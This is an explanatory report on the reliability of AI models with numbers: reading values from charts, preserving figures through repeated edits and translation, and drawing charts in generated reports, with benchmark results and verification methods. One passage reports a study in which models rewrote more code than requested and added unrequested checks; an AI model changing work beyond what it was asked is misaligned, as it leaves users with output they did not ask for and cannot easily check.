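where $p$ is the bar's position in the gap, from 0 at the lower mark to 1 at the upper. The true revenue of 438.9 million dollars corresponds to a $p$ of 0.78. A model that judges it to be 0.7 will report 435 million. Models don't necessarily perform this calculation, but a correct reading has to agree with it. A logarithmic axis needs a different formula, because equal distances on it stand for equal ratios. Halfway between 10 and 100 on such an axis is about 32, not 55.

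The earlier steps can also fail. A model that confuses the colours will report the South's 171.8 million, and one that picks the wrong year will report 412.6. The unit often appears only in the title of the vertical axis. In *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026), a test on figures with several panels, most models made notably more spelling errors in vertical-axis labels than in horizontal-axis ones, probably because the text runs sideways and a colour scale may have its own label nearby.

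A model may also skip the measurement and answer from memory, as some did with drug doses in a text. To prevent this, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses bar charts with meaningless names for every series and category, so a model can get the value only from the bar.

### Charts with and without printed values

If the chart prints "438.9" above the bar, the model can copy the label, which is much easier than estimating the bar's height. It still has to choose the right label, and the label itself can be wrong, as on OpenAI's slide about deception rates.

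*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on charts without such labels. Most models reliably reproduced the rows, columns and headings of the underlying table but didn't recover accurate values. The researchers also interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts. One had noticed that models often repeat a value in several consecutive cells. The interviewees could easily spot missing entries but had no way to tell whether the other entries were accurate.

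The same researchers trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model to read single marks against an axis before they taught it to extract whole tables. It then produced more accurate values than any other model they tested, including much larger ones. Evidently, general training does not fully develop a model's ability to read positions against an axis.

### How small misreadings become large errors

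Suppose a model reads the North's two bars as 415 and 435 million dollars, when the true values are 412.6 and 438.9. Each reading is within 1 per cent of the true value, but the growth rate calculated from them is 20 ÷ 415, or 4.8 per cent, which is a quarter lower than the 6.4 per cent in the table.

This happens because growth depends on the difference between the readings, which is much smaller than the readings themselves. If $g$ is the true growth rate, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the relative errors in the earlier and later readings, then

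$$\text{error in growth} \approx (1+g)(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$$

Here the 2024 reading is 0.6 per cent too high and the 2025 reading is 0.9 per cent too low, which makes the growth rate about 1.6 percentage points too low. Errors in the same direction largely cancel, so a model that read both bars 1 per cent too high would still calculate growth of 6.4 per cent.

The next table shows the range of growth rates a model could calculate if each reading were off by up to 1 or 5 per cent.

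| | True change (%) | Readings within 1% | Readings within 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North | +6.4 | +4.3 to +8.5 | −3.8 to +17.6 |
| South | −8.3 | −10.1 to −6.4 | −17.0 to +1.4 |
| Total | +1.8 | −0.2 to +3.9 | −7.9 to +12.5 |

Even with readings within 1 per cent, the model could report that total revenue fell. At 5 per cent, a tolerance that several chart tests use, it could get the direction wrong in every row. But the model doesn't have to calculate the direction, because it can compare the heights of the bars directly. "Revenue in the North rose" is therefore fairly safe to write from a picture if the difference is clearly visible. "Revenue in the North rose by 4.8 per cent" is more precise than the readings can support, and a word such as "slightly" or "sharply" may be too, if the report has defined it by a percentage.

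Stacked charts have the same problem even for single values. If the South's bar sits on top of the North's, its value is the height of the whole stack minus the height of the boundary, or 610.7 − 438.9. A model that reads the top 1 per cent too low and the boundary 1 per cent too high gets 161.3 million dollars for the South, 6 per cent too low.

This may help explain why models do worst on area charts, which often stack filled regions. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), a Gemini model scored 95.18 out of 100 on grouped bars and 79.20 on area charts. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 48.39 to 13.94. Misread values were the main error for both strong and weak models, well ahead of mistakes about the chart's structure. Combining several outputs from the same model raised the share of correct data by 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points. Averaging outputs this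 way can reduce scattered errors but can't remove an error that every output shares.

### Errors in chart captions in 2023

*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of factual errors in chart descriptions. People marked the errors in every sentence of 1,187 captions from six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Bard. They used seven error types, shown here with examples from the invented company.

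| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | "The North took in 483.9 million dollars in 2025." |
| Label | A name or category | "The South was the larger region." |
| Trend | The direction of a change or comparison | "Revenue in the North fell." |
| Magnitude | The strength of a change | "Total revenue soared." |
| Out of context | The chart contains no such information | "Revenue in the West was flat." |
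| Nonsense | The words make no sense | "In 2025 the North of the." |
| Grammatical | The grammar | "Revenue in the North are rise." |

Of the 1,187 captions, 974, or 82.06 per cent, contained at least one factual error, not counting grammatical errors. The rate for GPT-4V and Bard was only slightly lower, at 81.27 per cent. Captions averaged between four and five sentences, and an error in one sentence was enough for the whole caption to count as wrong. Counted by sentence, the error rate was 52 per cent. Every system in the study is now long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest.

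GPT-4V and Bard made significantly fewer errors on charts from the Pew Research Center, most of which have their values printed on them, than on a collection of simpler charts. Small models trained specially on charts showed the opposite pattern. Huang and colleagues suspect that the large models relied on printed numbers while the small ones had learned to read the axis. The two collections differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove this, but it is still relevant to choosing a chart for a model.

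The study also tried to correct the captions. One caption for a public opinion chart named crime as the top concern, at 44 per cent, but the chart showed health and social security on top, at 47 per cent. When GPT-4V was asked to correct the caption, it only reordered the wrong items. The study's method used a specially trained model to convert the chart into a table, then had GPT-4 compare the caption with the table. This fixed every wrong value and label in the caption. In a human evaluation on 90 charts, captions corrected this way had about half as many errors as those corrected by GPT-4V.

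### Chart reading in 2026

Models have improved much since then, and the older tests no longer separate the best ones. *ChartMuseum* (2025) contains 1,162 questions about real charts, many of which require judging shapes and positions instead of reading text. The models of May 2025 did much worse than people on such questions. By 2026 several models scored above 80 per cent, according to Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. Surge AI also reports that leading models score about 90 per cent on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers.

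Models may score high on a public test partly because they saw some of its questions in training. Mercor, another data company, extended CharXiv with a private set of questions, and the models it lists scored about 9 to 12 points lower on that set. The gap may also exist because the new questions are harder.

*PlotPick* (May 2026) provides the best evidence on how accurately models extract numbers from different types of chart. It counts a value as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the true one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did very well on six common types, such as bar charts, line charts and histograms, and much worse on twelve others. The six common types include bar and line charts with printed values, which raises their average score. The scoring compares sets of values, so a model that swapped two regions' values would apparently lose no points.

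The hardest current test is Surge AI's *Chartography*, which uses specialised charts such as survival curves, contour maps and candlestick charts of share prices. Professionals who work with these charts wrote the questions and set an acceptable range for each answer. For example, the height of an average four-year-old girl on a growth chart is 100.5 centimetres, and the test accepts 100 to 101, whereas a tolerance of 5 per cent would accept about 95.5 to 105.5.

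| Test | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| PlotPick, six common chart types | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9 |
| PlotPick, twelve other types | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8 |
| CharXiv, public questions | GPT-5.5 | 94.6 |
| CharXiv, Mercor's extended set | GPT-5.5 | 82.7 |
| Chartography | Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 |
| Chartography | GPT-6 Astra | 71.0 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3 |
| Chartography | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0 |

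The best score when Surge AI introduced Chartography was GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 per cent, and newer models have made rapid progress. The earlier models often found the right curve but misjudged its height, in one case by two gridlines. Longer reasoning usually didn't help, because the model kept its first misreading and calculated correctly from it. A reader who checks only the reasoning would find little wrong with such an answer.

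### Whole tables from charts

A description of a chart usually needs several values, and getting them all right is harder than getting one right. In *ChartAnchor*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 8,068 charts of 30 types, along with the column headings of the underlying tables, and asked them to fill in the rows. A row counted as correct only if every cell was within the tolerance. The scores below are F1 scores, so both wrong and missing rows lower them.

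| Model | Exact | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.15 | 46.48 | 54.72 |
| GPT-5 | 17.64 | 45.89 | 55.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.65 | 38.29 | 47.11 |
| GPT-4o | 8.65 | 24.69 | 37.72 |

The low scores for exact matches are not very informative, because nobody can read 438.9 from a bar without a label. The scores at a 10 per cent tolerance are more worrying. At that tolerance, 77 per cent of the rows that GPT-5 gave were correct, but it recovered only 54 per cent of the rows in the true tables, so many of its failures were omissions.

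These results look far worse than PlotPick's 93.9 per cent, although both tests allow a 5 per cent error. ChartAnchor grades whole rows instead of single values, includes three-dimensional and circular charts that are particularly difficult for models, and tested older models. Its scores therefore don't show the error rate for a simple bar chart in a business report.

ChartAnchor also asked models to write code that reproduces each chart. GPT-5 scored 92.3 for layout but 46.55 for the data. A redrawn chart can therefore look much like the original but contain different numbers, which also matters when a model produces the charts in its own report.

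### Questions with a false premise

A request for a description can itself contain a mistake. If someone asks a model to explain why revenue in the South rose, but the chart shows that it fell, the model should say so. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,062 questions about scientific charts. Some were ordinary, while others were irrelevant to the chart, asked for information it didn't contain, or assumed something it contradicted.

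| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary questions | Missing information | False premise | All questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.63 | 69.77 | 19.05 | 54.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.58 | 52.62 | 49.52 | 49.34 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 70.71 | 29.07 | 19.52 | 34.46 |

More than three-quarters of the questions had no answer in the chart, so the overall score mostly measures whether a model reports that the answer is missing. GPT-5's overall score of 34.46 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it misread two-thirds of the charts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest overall score, although it was 20 points behind GPT-5 on ordinary questions. Extra reasoning hardly changed GPT-5's result. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o graded the answers, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

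A request to describe a chart should not assume what the chart shows. "Describe the growth in each region" encourages the model to report growth in both regions, while "describe how revenue changed in each region" also allows it to report a fall.

### Changing the data to test the reading

One way to test a model's reading of a chart without knowing the right answer is to redraw the chart with different colours or fonts and ask again. If the answer changes, at least one reading must be wrong. The test won't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

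Khanbayov and Kurban (August 2026) studied a stronger check in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*. It changes the data by a known amount, redraws the chart in the same style, and tests whether the model's answer changes to match. If a model reads the North's bar as 435 and every value in the data then doubles, it should read 870 from the new chart. The check allows numbers to differ by up to 5 per cent, so an answer of 800 means that at least one of the readings is wrong.

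Khanbayov and Kurban tried it on ChartQA, an established collection of questions about real charts. They sampled 300 questions and set aside 70 that didn't ask for a number. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted a table from the chart for 218 of the remaining 230. They redrew each of these charts twice, once with the extracted values and once with those values doubled, and asked two other models the question about both versions.

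| Model | Correct answers (%) | Answers that failed to double (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7 | 22.0 |

The more accurate model was also more consistent. But GPT-4o answered 38.7 per cent of the questions wrongly and failed the check on 47.5 per cent, so at least 8.8 per cent of its answers were correct but still failed. In those cases, it may have read the original chart correctly and the doubled one wrongly. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at an answer again, but it doesn't prove the answer is wrong. A few questions also asked for a count, which shouldn't double, but removing them changed the failure rates by less than 1.5 percentage points.

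Doubling also fails to catch errors proportional to the value. If a model always reads 10 per cent too high, it reads the North's 438.9 as 482.8. After doubling, the true value is 877.8 and the model reads 965.6. This is exactly twice its first answer, so the model passes even though both answers are wrong.

The algebra shows why. Let the model's reading of a true value $a$ be $\alpha a + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is an error of scale and $\beta$ a fixed error. The reading after doubling, minus twice the original reading, is

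$$(2\alpha a + \beta) - 2(\alpha a + \beta) = -\beta$$

The scale error $\alpha$ has disappeared, so doubling can reveal only the fixed error. Adding a constant $\delta$ to the data does the reverse. The new reading should be $\delta$ higher, but it differs from that by

$$(\alpha(a+\delta)+\beta) - (\alpha a+\beta+\delta) = \delta(\alpha-1)$$

which depends only on the scale error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two changes together detect every error of this form.

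However, their proof assumes that the check tolerates no difference, and the actual check allows 5 per cent. If the North's revenue increases by 100 million dollars, the reading from the model that reads 10 per cent too high should rise from 482.8 to 582.8, but it rises to 592.8. The difference is only 1.7 per cent, so the model passes again. Adding 600 million produces a difference of 5.5 per cent and exposes the error. A model that always reads 4 per cent too high would pass no matter how much one added.

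The test can also miss confused labels. A model that always reads the South's bars when asked about the North will pass if every value doubles. It would fail if only the North's values doubled, because it would keep reporting the South's unchanged revenue. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from three small open models, Khanbayov and Kurban classed 151 as errors of scale or offset and 49 as confused labels. Their full set of changes detected 92.1 per cent of the scale or offset errors and 29.8 per cent of the confused labels.

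Anyone who can redraw a chart already has its data. For a question about a single value, comparing the model's answer with the data is simpler than redrawing the chart with doubled values, and it would catch a model that reads values 10 per cent too high. The redrawing check is more useful for complicated questions, where the correct answer takes effort to work out but should clearly double. It can also help compare models before choosing one.

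### Using the data behind the chart

If the data behind a chart are available, the model should receive them as a table and take all its numbers from there. It can still make mistakes with the table, but it doesn't have to estimate values from the image. Adding the image helps when the text has to describe what readers will see, such as an axis that starts at 400 million dollars.

The data behind a chart are often easy to obtain. A chart in a spreadsheet is linked to the cells that hold its data, and many statistical offices publish a table beside each chart. Some charts are vector graphics, which store the coordinates of every bar. Software can use those coordinates to recover the values far more precisely than a model can from a picture.

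When a chart exists only as a picture, a person can use a tool such as WebPlotDigitizer, which calculates values after the user marks known points on the axes and clicks on the data. He, Peng and colleagues interviewed five people, all of whom relied mainly on such tools but found the work tedious. If a model reads the chart instead, it should first list its readings in a table so that someone can compare them with the picture. The text should then give the readings as approximate, for example "about 435 million dollars", and leave out growth rates that depend on small differences between them.

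## Rewriting and editing text that contains figures

People often ask a model to shorten, simplify or translate a finished draft, or to change one paragraph of it. Even if the draft's numbers are all correct and the model doesn't have to look up or calculate any, the new version can contain wrong ones. The model usually generates the whole text again, including the parts nobody asked it to change, and nothing guarantees that those parts will come out the same.

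A language model can need many tokens to write a single number. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 into five tokens (922, a comma, 436, a full stop and 38), while Gemini 2.5 Pro splits it into ten, one for each character. A mistake in one token produces another well-formed number, which a spell-checker won't flag.

Models also tend to change more than the task requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave five leading models computer programs that were already nearly correct. The models often rewrote how the program handled its data or added checks that nobody had requested, rather than making a small repair. Telling them to preserve the original code helped. The study didn't test prose, but a similar instruction is easy to add when asking a model to edit a report.

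Asking a model to simplify text further raises the risk of losing content. *RLDE* (2026) trained a model to make paragraphs easier to read. Without a penalty for losing meaning, the model's edits kept 55 per cent of the text's length and 62 per cent of its meaning, by the study's measure. With the full set of rewards and penalties, they kept 97 per cent of the length and 93 per cent of the meaning, while the gain in reading ease fell only from 14.2 to 10.1 points. The measure covers meaning in general, so it doesn't show how many of the losses were numbers.

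### What a rewrite can do to a number

The sentences below describe the invented company from the example table. Each "before" is correct.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding without saying so | The North took in 438.9 million dollars. | The North took in 440 million dollars. |
| Lost unit | The South took in 171.8 million dollars. | The South took in 171.8 dollars. |
| Lost period | Revenue in the South fell by 8.3 per cent in 2025. | Revenue in the South is falling by 8.3 per cent a year. |
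| Percentage turned into points | The South's share of revenue fell by 9.9 per cent. | The South's share of revenue fell by 9.9 percentage points. |
| Dropped qualifier | Revenue in the North grew by 6.4 per cent. | Revenue grew by 6.4 per cent. |
| Number moved to another subject | The North took in 438.9 million dollars. The South took in 171.8 million, down 8.3 per cent. | The North took in 438.9 million dollars, down 8.3 per cent, and the South took in 171.8 million. |
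| Update in one place only | The prose and the table both give 171.8 million for the South. | The prose gives 174.2 million and the table still gives 171.8. |

Some of these errors are large even though the digits stay the same. A fall of 9.9 percentage points would take the South's share from 31.2 to 21.3 per cent, but the true 2025 share is 28.1 per cent. Without "in the North", the 6.4 per cent growth rate would seem to describe the whole company, which grew by 1.8 per cent.

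The rounding error is the mildest, and users sometimes want figures rounded. "About 440 million" would be a fair simplification of 438.9 million, but leaving out "about" is a mistake because a reader will then take 440 million as accurate to the nearest million.

A different mistake is to make the requested change in only one place. Suppose the accountants revise the South's 2025 revenue from 171.8 to 174.2 million dollars. The company's total then rises from 610.7 to 613.1 million, the South's fall shrinks from 8.3 to 7.0 per cent, the company's growth rises from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent, and both regions' shares change. A model that replaces only the 171.8 leaves all these derived numbers out of date, along with any chart that shows them.

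### Twenty edits to the same document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much repeated editing damages documents. Their April 2026 test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 types of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation.

Grading an edit normally requires someone to prepare the right result. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one task, a model splits the ledger of a non-profit organisation into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any loss of content counts as damage. The score after $k$ edits is

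$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s,\ \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k/2$ such round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, which the researchers report as a percentage.

Each type of document has its own similarity program. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, amounts and steps. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the similarity score sharply, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect.

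The main experiment put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The models started from real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that they didn't need. Six of the models scored as follows.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
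| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the 19 models lost about half the document. Python code was the exception, with 17 models scoring 98 or more after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high on only 11 of the 52 document types. Performance after a few edits is also a poor guide to performance after many, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

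These scores describe whole documents, and a missing paragraph or a misplaced entry also lowers them, so Gemini's 80.9 does not mean that 19 per cent of the numbers were wrong.

Laban and colleagues name earnings statements among the document types that models handled worst. They also tested GPT-5.4 on ledgers, spreadsheets, calendars, playlists and satellite data of different lengths. After 20 edits, its pooled score was 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens, 79.0 for 4,000 and 59.9 for 10,000. Splitting a long report into sections before editing should therefore help.

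Numbers may not be the main difficulty. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 did slightly better on documents with a high proportion of numbers, and it did worse on those that read like ordinary prose. Business reports scatter their figures through ordinary prose, so this advantage is probably smaller for them than for ledgers.

Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures caused more than 80 per cent of the total loss for every model. By the twentieth edit, 38.1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's had included at least one. A model may therefore edit a report well five times and then seriously damage it on the sixth.

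Deletions caused 70 to 73 per cent of the loss for the two weakest models but 22 to 27 per cent for the two Claude models, whose losses came mostly from content that was still there but wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content because the document keeps roughly its original length.

The method can't be used for shortening or simplifying, since nobody can restore what a summary leaves out. A low score doesn't show which of the two edits went wrong, and the first edit may be bad even when the score is high. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the step easier to reverse and raised the scores a little.

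### Quality scores that miss the damage

Writing a similarity program for every type of document takes work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether general methods could replace these programs. They compared scores from several general methods with their own scores on 9,851 edited documents. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, matched their scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.634, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents in the same order.

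Much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as documents that had lost most of their text. Among documents within 20 per cent of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.474, so the judge's ranking explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in the other ranking. Measures of shared wording reached a correlation of about 0.40 and tended to penalise harmless rewording. Model judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the original, and a report with one wrong growth rate looks almost exactly like the original.

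A study of translation found the same weakness with numbers. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents into Indian languages. Some instructions called for the language's own digits in prose but ordinary digits in code, formulas and web addresses. The model sometimes used Hindi digits there anyway, partly because the instructions ended with a reminder to use them.

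Removing the reminder cut the number of detected violations from 1,012 to 607. The average quality score from a model judge, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 96.0 to 96.1, so by that score alone the two versions looked equally good. The judge was also unreliable at checking the digits themselves. It flagged legitimate mathematics when its instructions stressed the correct script and missed real errors when they stressed it less.

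### Would better tools prevent the damage?

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python programs. With these tools, scores after 20 edits were about 6 points lower on average, although GPT-5.4's score fell only about 3 points, from 71.5 to 68.3.

The programmer Simon Willison disputed this finding in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper. The tool the models used to edit a file replaced its entire contents, so they were still rewriting whole documents. Willison pointed out that modern coding assistants have commands that replace or insert a specific piece of text and leave the rest alone.

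The objection is a good one, though the models could have made such replacements with a Python program. GPT-5.4 used Python for 45 per cent of its changes to files and wrote out the file for another 49 per cent. Laban told VentureBeat, in *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, that models fall back on rewriting files when they can't write a reliable program for the task, and recommends narrow tools, such as a function that moves one entry in a ledger.

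Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* acknowledges that the experiment's simple set-up doesn't represent products designed for specific work, which may check each step. The experiment therefore shows that access to files and Python is not enough, but it leaves open how well a model would do with good editing commands.

The newest models probably do better than the table suggests, because the models tested date from March 2026 or earlier and OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 on this test in 16 months. Long editing jobs were still a problem in July 2026, when *DocOps* (2026) tested models with tools on 210 tasks in ordinary file formats. Performance fell substantially when a task required many dependent steps or the model had to preserve the file's structure.

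### Number formats and translation

A translator sometimes has to change how a number looks without changing its value. In German, 438.9 million becomes 438,9 million, because a comma marks the decimals and a full stop separates the thousands. Reddy and colleagues list six conventions, and the same characters can mean different numbers under different conventions. "4.359" is slightly more than four in the United States and more than four thousand in much of Europe. A translator who copies it unchanged can make the number wrong by a factor of 1,000.

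Reddy and colleagues tested four large models on numbers written in 20 scripts with digits other than the usual 0 to 9. When the models only had to convert a number into ordinary digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 92 per cent of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B 77 per cent. None of the four made a mistake with Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, but Gemini converted only 37 per cent of the Chinese numbers correctly and Llama only 20 per cent.

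Arithmetic was much harder. When the researchers wrote the same sums in the other scripts, average accuracy fell by about 66 to 87 per cent, depending on the model. Listing which digit corresponds to which helped most, while naming the script in the instructions didn't noticeably help. The models are no longer new, but the result suggests calculating every growth rate and share before translating, so that the translator only has to convert finished numbers.

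### How small risks add up

Suppose a report contains 40 numbers, and each has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving a full rewrite. That rate is an assumption for the example and does not come from any of these studies. If a damaged number never returns to its correct value, then after $n$ rewrites

$$\text{expected wrong numbers} = 40\,(1 - 0.995^{n})$$

$$\text{chance that all are right} = 0.995^{40n}$$

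| Rewrites | Expected wrong numbers | Chance that all 40 are right (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 | 82 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 2 |

A survival rate that sounds excellent thus leaves about two errors after ten rewrites. For a 95 per cent chance that the report has no errors at that point, each number would need a 99.987 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, which allows about one error in 7,800 copies.

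The last column assumes that errors are independent, but the bursts in DELEGATE-52 suggest they aren't. Suppose instead that 95 per cent of rewrites introduce no errors and the other 5 per cent each damage a random tenth of the numbers. Each number still has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving a rewrite, and the expected number of errors after ten rewrites is still about two. But the chance that all 40 numbers are right is now $0.95^{10}$, or 60 per cent, and a report that does contain errors has about five on average.

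It is worth checking the numbers after every rewrite. Most checks will find nothing, but when one finds a bad rewrite, the user can go back to the previous version before making further edits to the faulty text.

### Safer ways to edit

The most effective precaution is to have the model change only the passage that needs changing. The model can supply the old and new wording, and ordinary software can make the replacement, leaving the rest of the file untouched. If each of ten edits covers a passage with four numbers instead of the whole report with 40, the chance that every number stays correct rises from 13 to 82 per cent, assuming errors are independent.

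*PatchWrite* (2026) applies this to research papers written with AI. The software limits each edit to a marked stretch of text and accepts it only if the document still compiles into a PDF and the numbers pass a check against the evidence. In a test with faults added on purpose, it scored 1.00 for preserving the rest of the paper, compared with 0.00 for the alternative. When the facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the version with limited edits in all 16 pairs they compared. But the researchers prepared the edits themselves, so the test doesn't show how well a model would choose them.

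A limited edit can leave related numbers out of date. Before asking a model to change the South's revenue, for example, the user has to find every total, percentage and chart that depends on it and include those in the request.

When the whole text has to change, for instance to suit a different audience, software can first replace each number and its unit with a placeholder such as `{N4}`. The model rewrites the text around the placeholders, and the software then puts the numbers back. This prevents the model from rounding a figure such as 438.9 million or dropping the word "million".

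Placeholders can also fail. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses them to hide personal data. A model dropped the brackets around some placeholders, so the software didn't recognise them and couldn't restore the originals. A simple safeguard is to count the placeholders before and after the rewrite and reject the result if any are missing or altered. The model can also attach a placeholder to the wrong region. Because it doesn't have the value, it has no basis for choosing between "edged down" and "slumped" to describe revenue, so it should leave such words unchanged.

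If the numbers were not locked, software can list every number in the old and new versions and show the differences. The list should include units and time periods, or "9.9 per cent" and "9.9 percentage points" will look the same. It should also count how often each number appears. If a report mentions both 171.8 and 187.3 million several times, a model could replace one with the other in a single sentence, and a list without counts would miss the change because both numbers would still be in the text.

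This comparison catches the rounding, the lost unit, the lost period and the change to percentage points in the table of errors above. It misses the dropped qualifier and the number that moved to another subject. Consider this rewrite:

- Before: "Revenue rose by 6.4 per cent in the North and fell by 8.3 per cent in the South."
- After: "Revenue rose by 8.3 per cent in the North and fell by 6.4 per cent in the South."

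Both rates are now wrong, but the two lists are identical. The comparison also can't detect a derived number that should have changed after an update, because an outdated number looks the same as one the model correctly preserved.

Comparing lists of the numbers in a text before and after editing will also raise false alarms. A model may correctly turn 438.9 million into 0.44 billion, or 8.3 per cent into "about a twelfth". The lists from a text and its translation will differ unless the software reads each one by the conventions of its own language. A summary should leave out many numbers, so it is more useful to check whether it contains any that are absent from the original.

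A person should therefore still compare each sentence that contains a number with its original. For a light edit, a program that highlights changed words makes this quick and also reveals dropped qualifiers. The comparison should always be with the last version that someone checked against the data. If each draft is compared only with the one before it, an error missed once will look correct in every later comparison.

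## Producing charts and text in one report

A model that turns data into a whole report has to choose the charts, make them and write the text around them. The order matters because the model can match a sentence to a chart only if the chart already exists. *EvidFuse* distinguishes three orders: writing the text first and then adding charts, making the charts first and then writing about them, and making each chart when the text needs it.

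### Three orders of work

Suppose a model writes the text of its report on the invented company first and leaves a placeholder for a chart, which a separate step has to fill. The report begins, "As the chart shows, revenue in the South has fallen steadily since 2022." The example table covers only 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't have the data needed to draw that chart.

No chart can now match both the table and the sentence. If the charting step plots the two years in the table, the chart doesn't support the sentence. If it leaves the chart out, the sentence refers to a missing chart, and Lin and Tang would give it a consistency score of zero. If it invents values for 2022 and 2023, the chart and the sentence agree, but both are unfaithful to the table. The last outcome is the worst, because the reader can't tell from the report that anything is wrong.

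Making the charts first prevents references to charts that don't exist, but it means choosing the charts before the model has worked out its argument. Suppose the only chart shows each region's revenue in millions of dollars, and the model then writes, "The South's share of revenue fell from 31.2 to 28.1 per cent, as the chart shows." The percentages are correct, but the chart doesn't show them. The sentence needs a chart of revenue shares, and the system can no longer make one. If the model receives the charts only as pictures, it also has to estimate values from them, which is error-prone.

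In the third order, the model stops before the sentence about shares, obtains a chart of them and then continues. This helps only with text written after the chart, so the model should request the chart before it describes the shares. If it has already written that the South's share "collapsed", a chart showing a fall from 31.2 to 28.1 per cent won't change the word.

### Charts drawn by code and charts generated as images

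Most report systems make a chart by having a model write a plotting program. If the program contains the value 438.9, the plotting software draws the top of the bar at 438.9 on the axis, and anyone can open the program to see what it plotted. An image model instead produces a picture from a written description, and no step checks the bars' heights against the data.

In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten image models 600 requests for infographics, each including the exact data. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 5,259 yes-or-no questions about the results, such as whether every data item appeared. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 90 per cent of the questions. It passed 98 per cent of those about titles, but only 86 per cent of those about whether sizes matched the values and 84 per cent of those about whether all the data were present.

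Only 49 per cent of its infographics passed every question, as did 12 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Some failures concerned decoration or layout, but others changed the data. Nano Banana Pro drew 16 bubbles when asked for a chart of 15 popular websites. The test dates from January 2026, so newer image models may do better. Code is still the safer choice for charts of data, because an image contains no list of plotted values and checking it means reading every bar from the picture.

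Code doesn't help if the program contains the wrong values. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,482 charting tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. It separately scored how well each model extracted values from the documents, calculated the quantities to plot and wrote the plotting program. The following results are for company filings, when the models received only the tables that contained the necessary values.

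| Model | Extracted values | Calculated values | Finished chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 42 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 29 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 | 18 | 57 |

The first two columns are F1 scores out of 100. The last is the percentage of yes-or-no questions about the chart that a model judge marked as passed. Claude Opus 4.5 made the best charts by this measure but had the lowest score for calculated values. Someone who looked only at the charts would prefer it to Gemini 3 Pro, whose calculated values scored more than twice as high.

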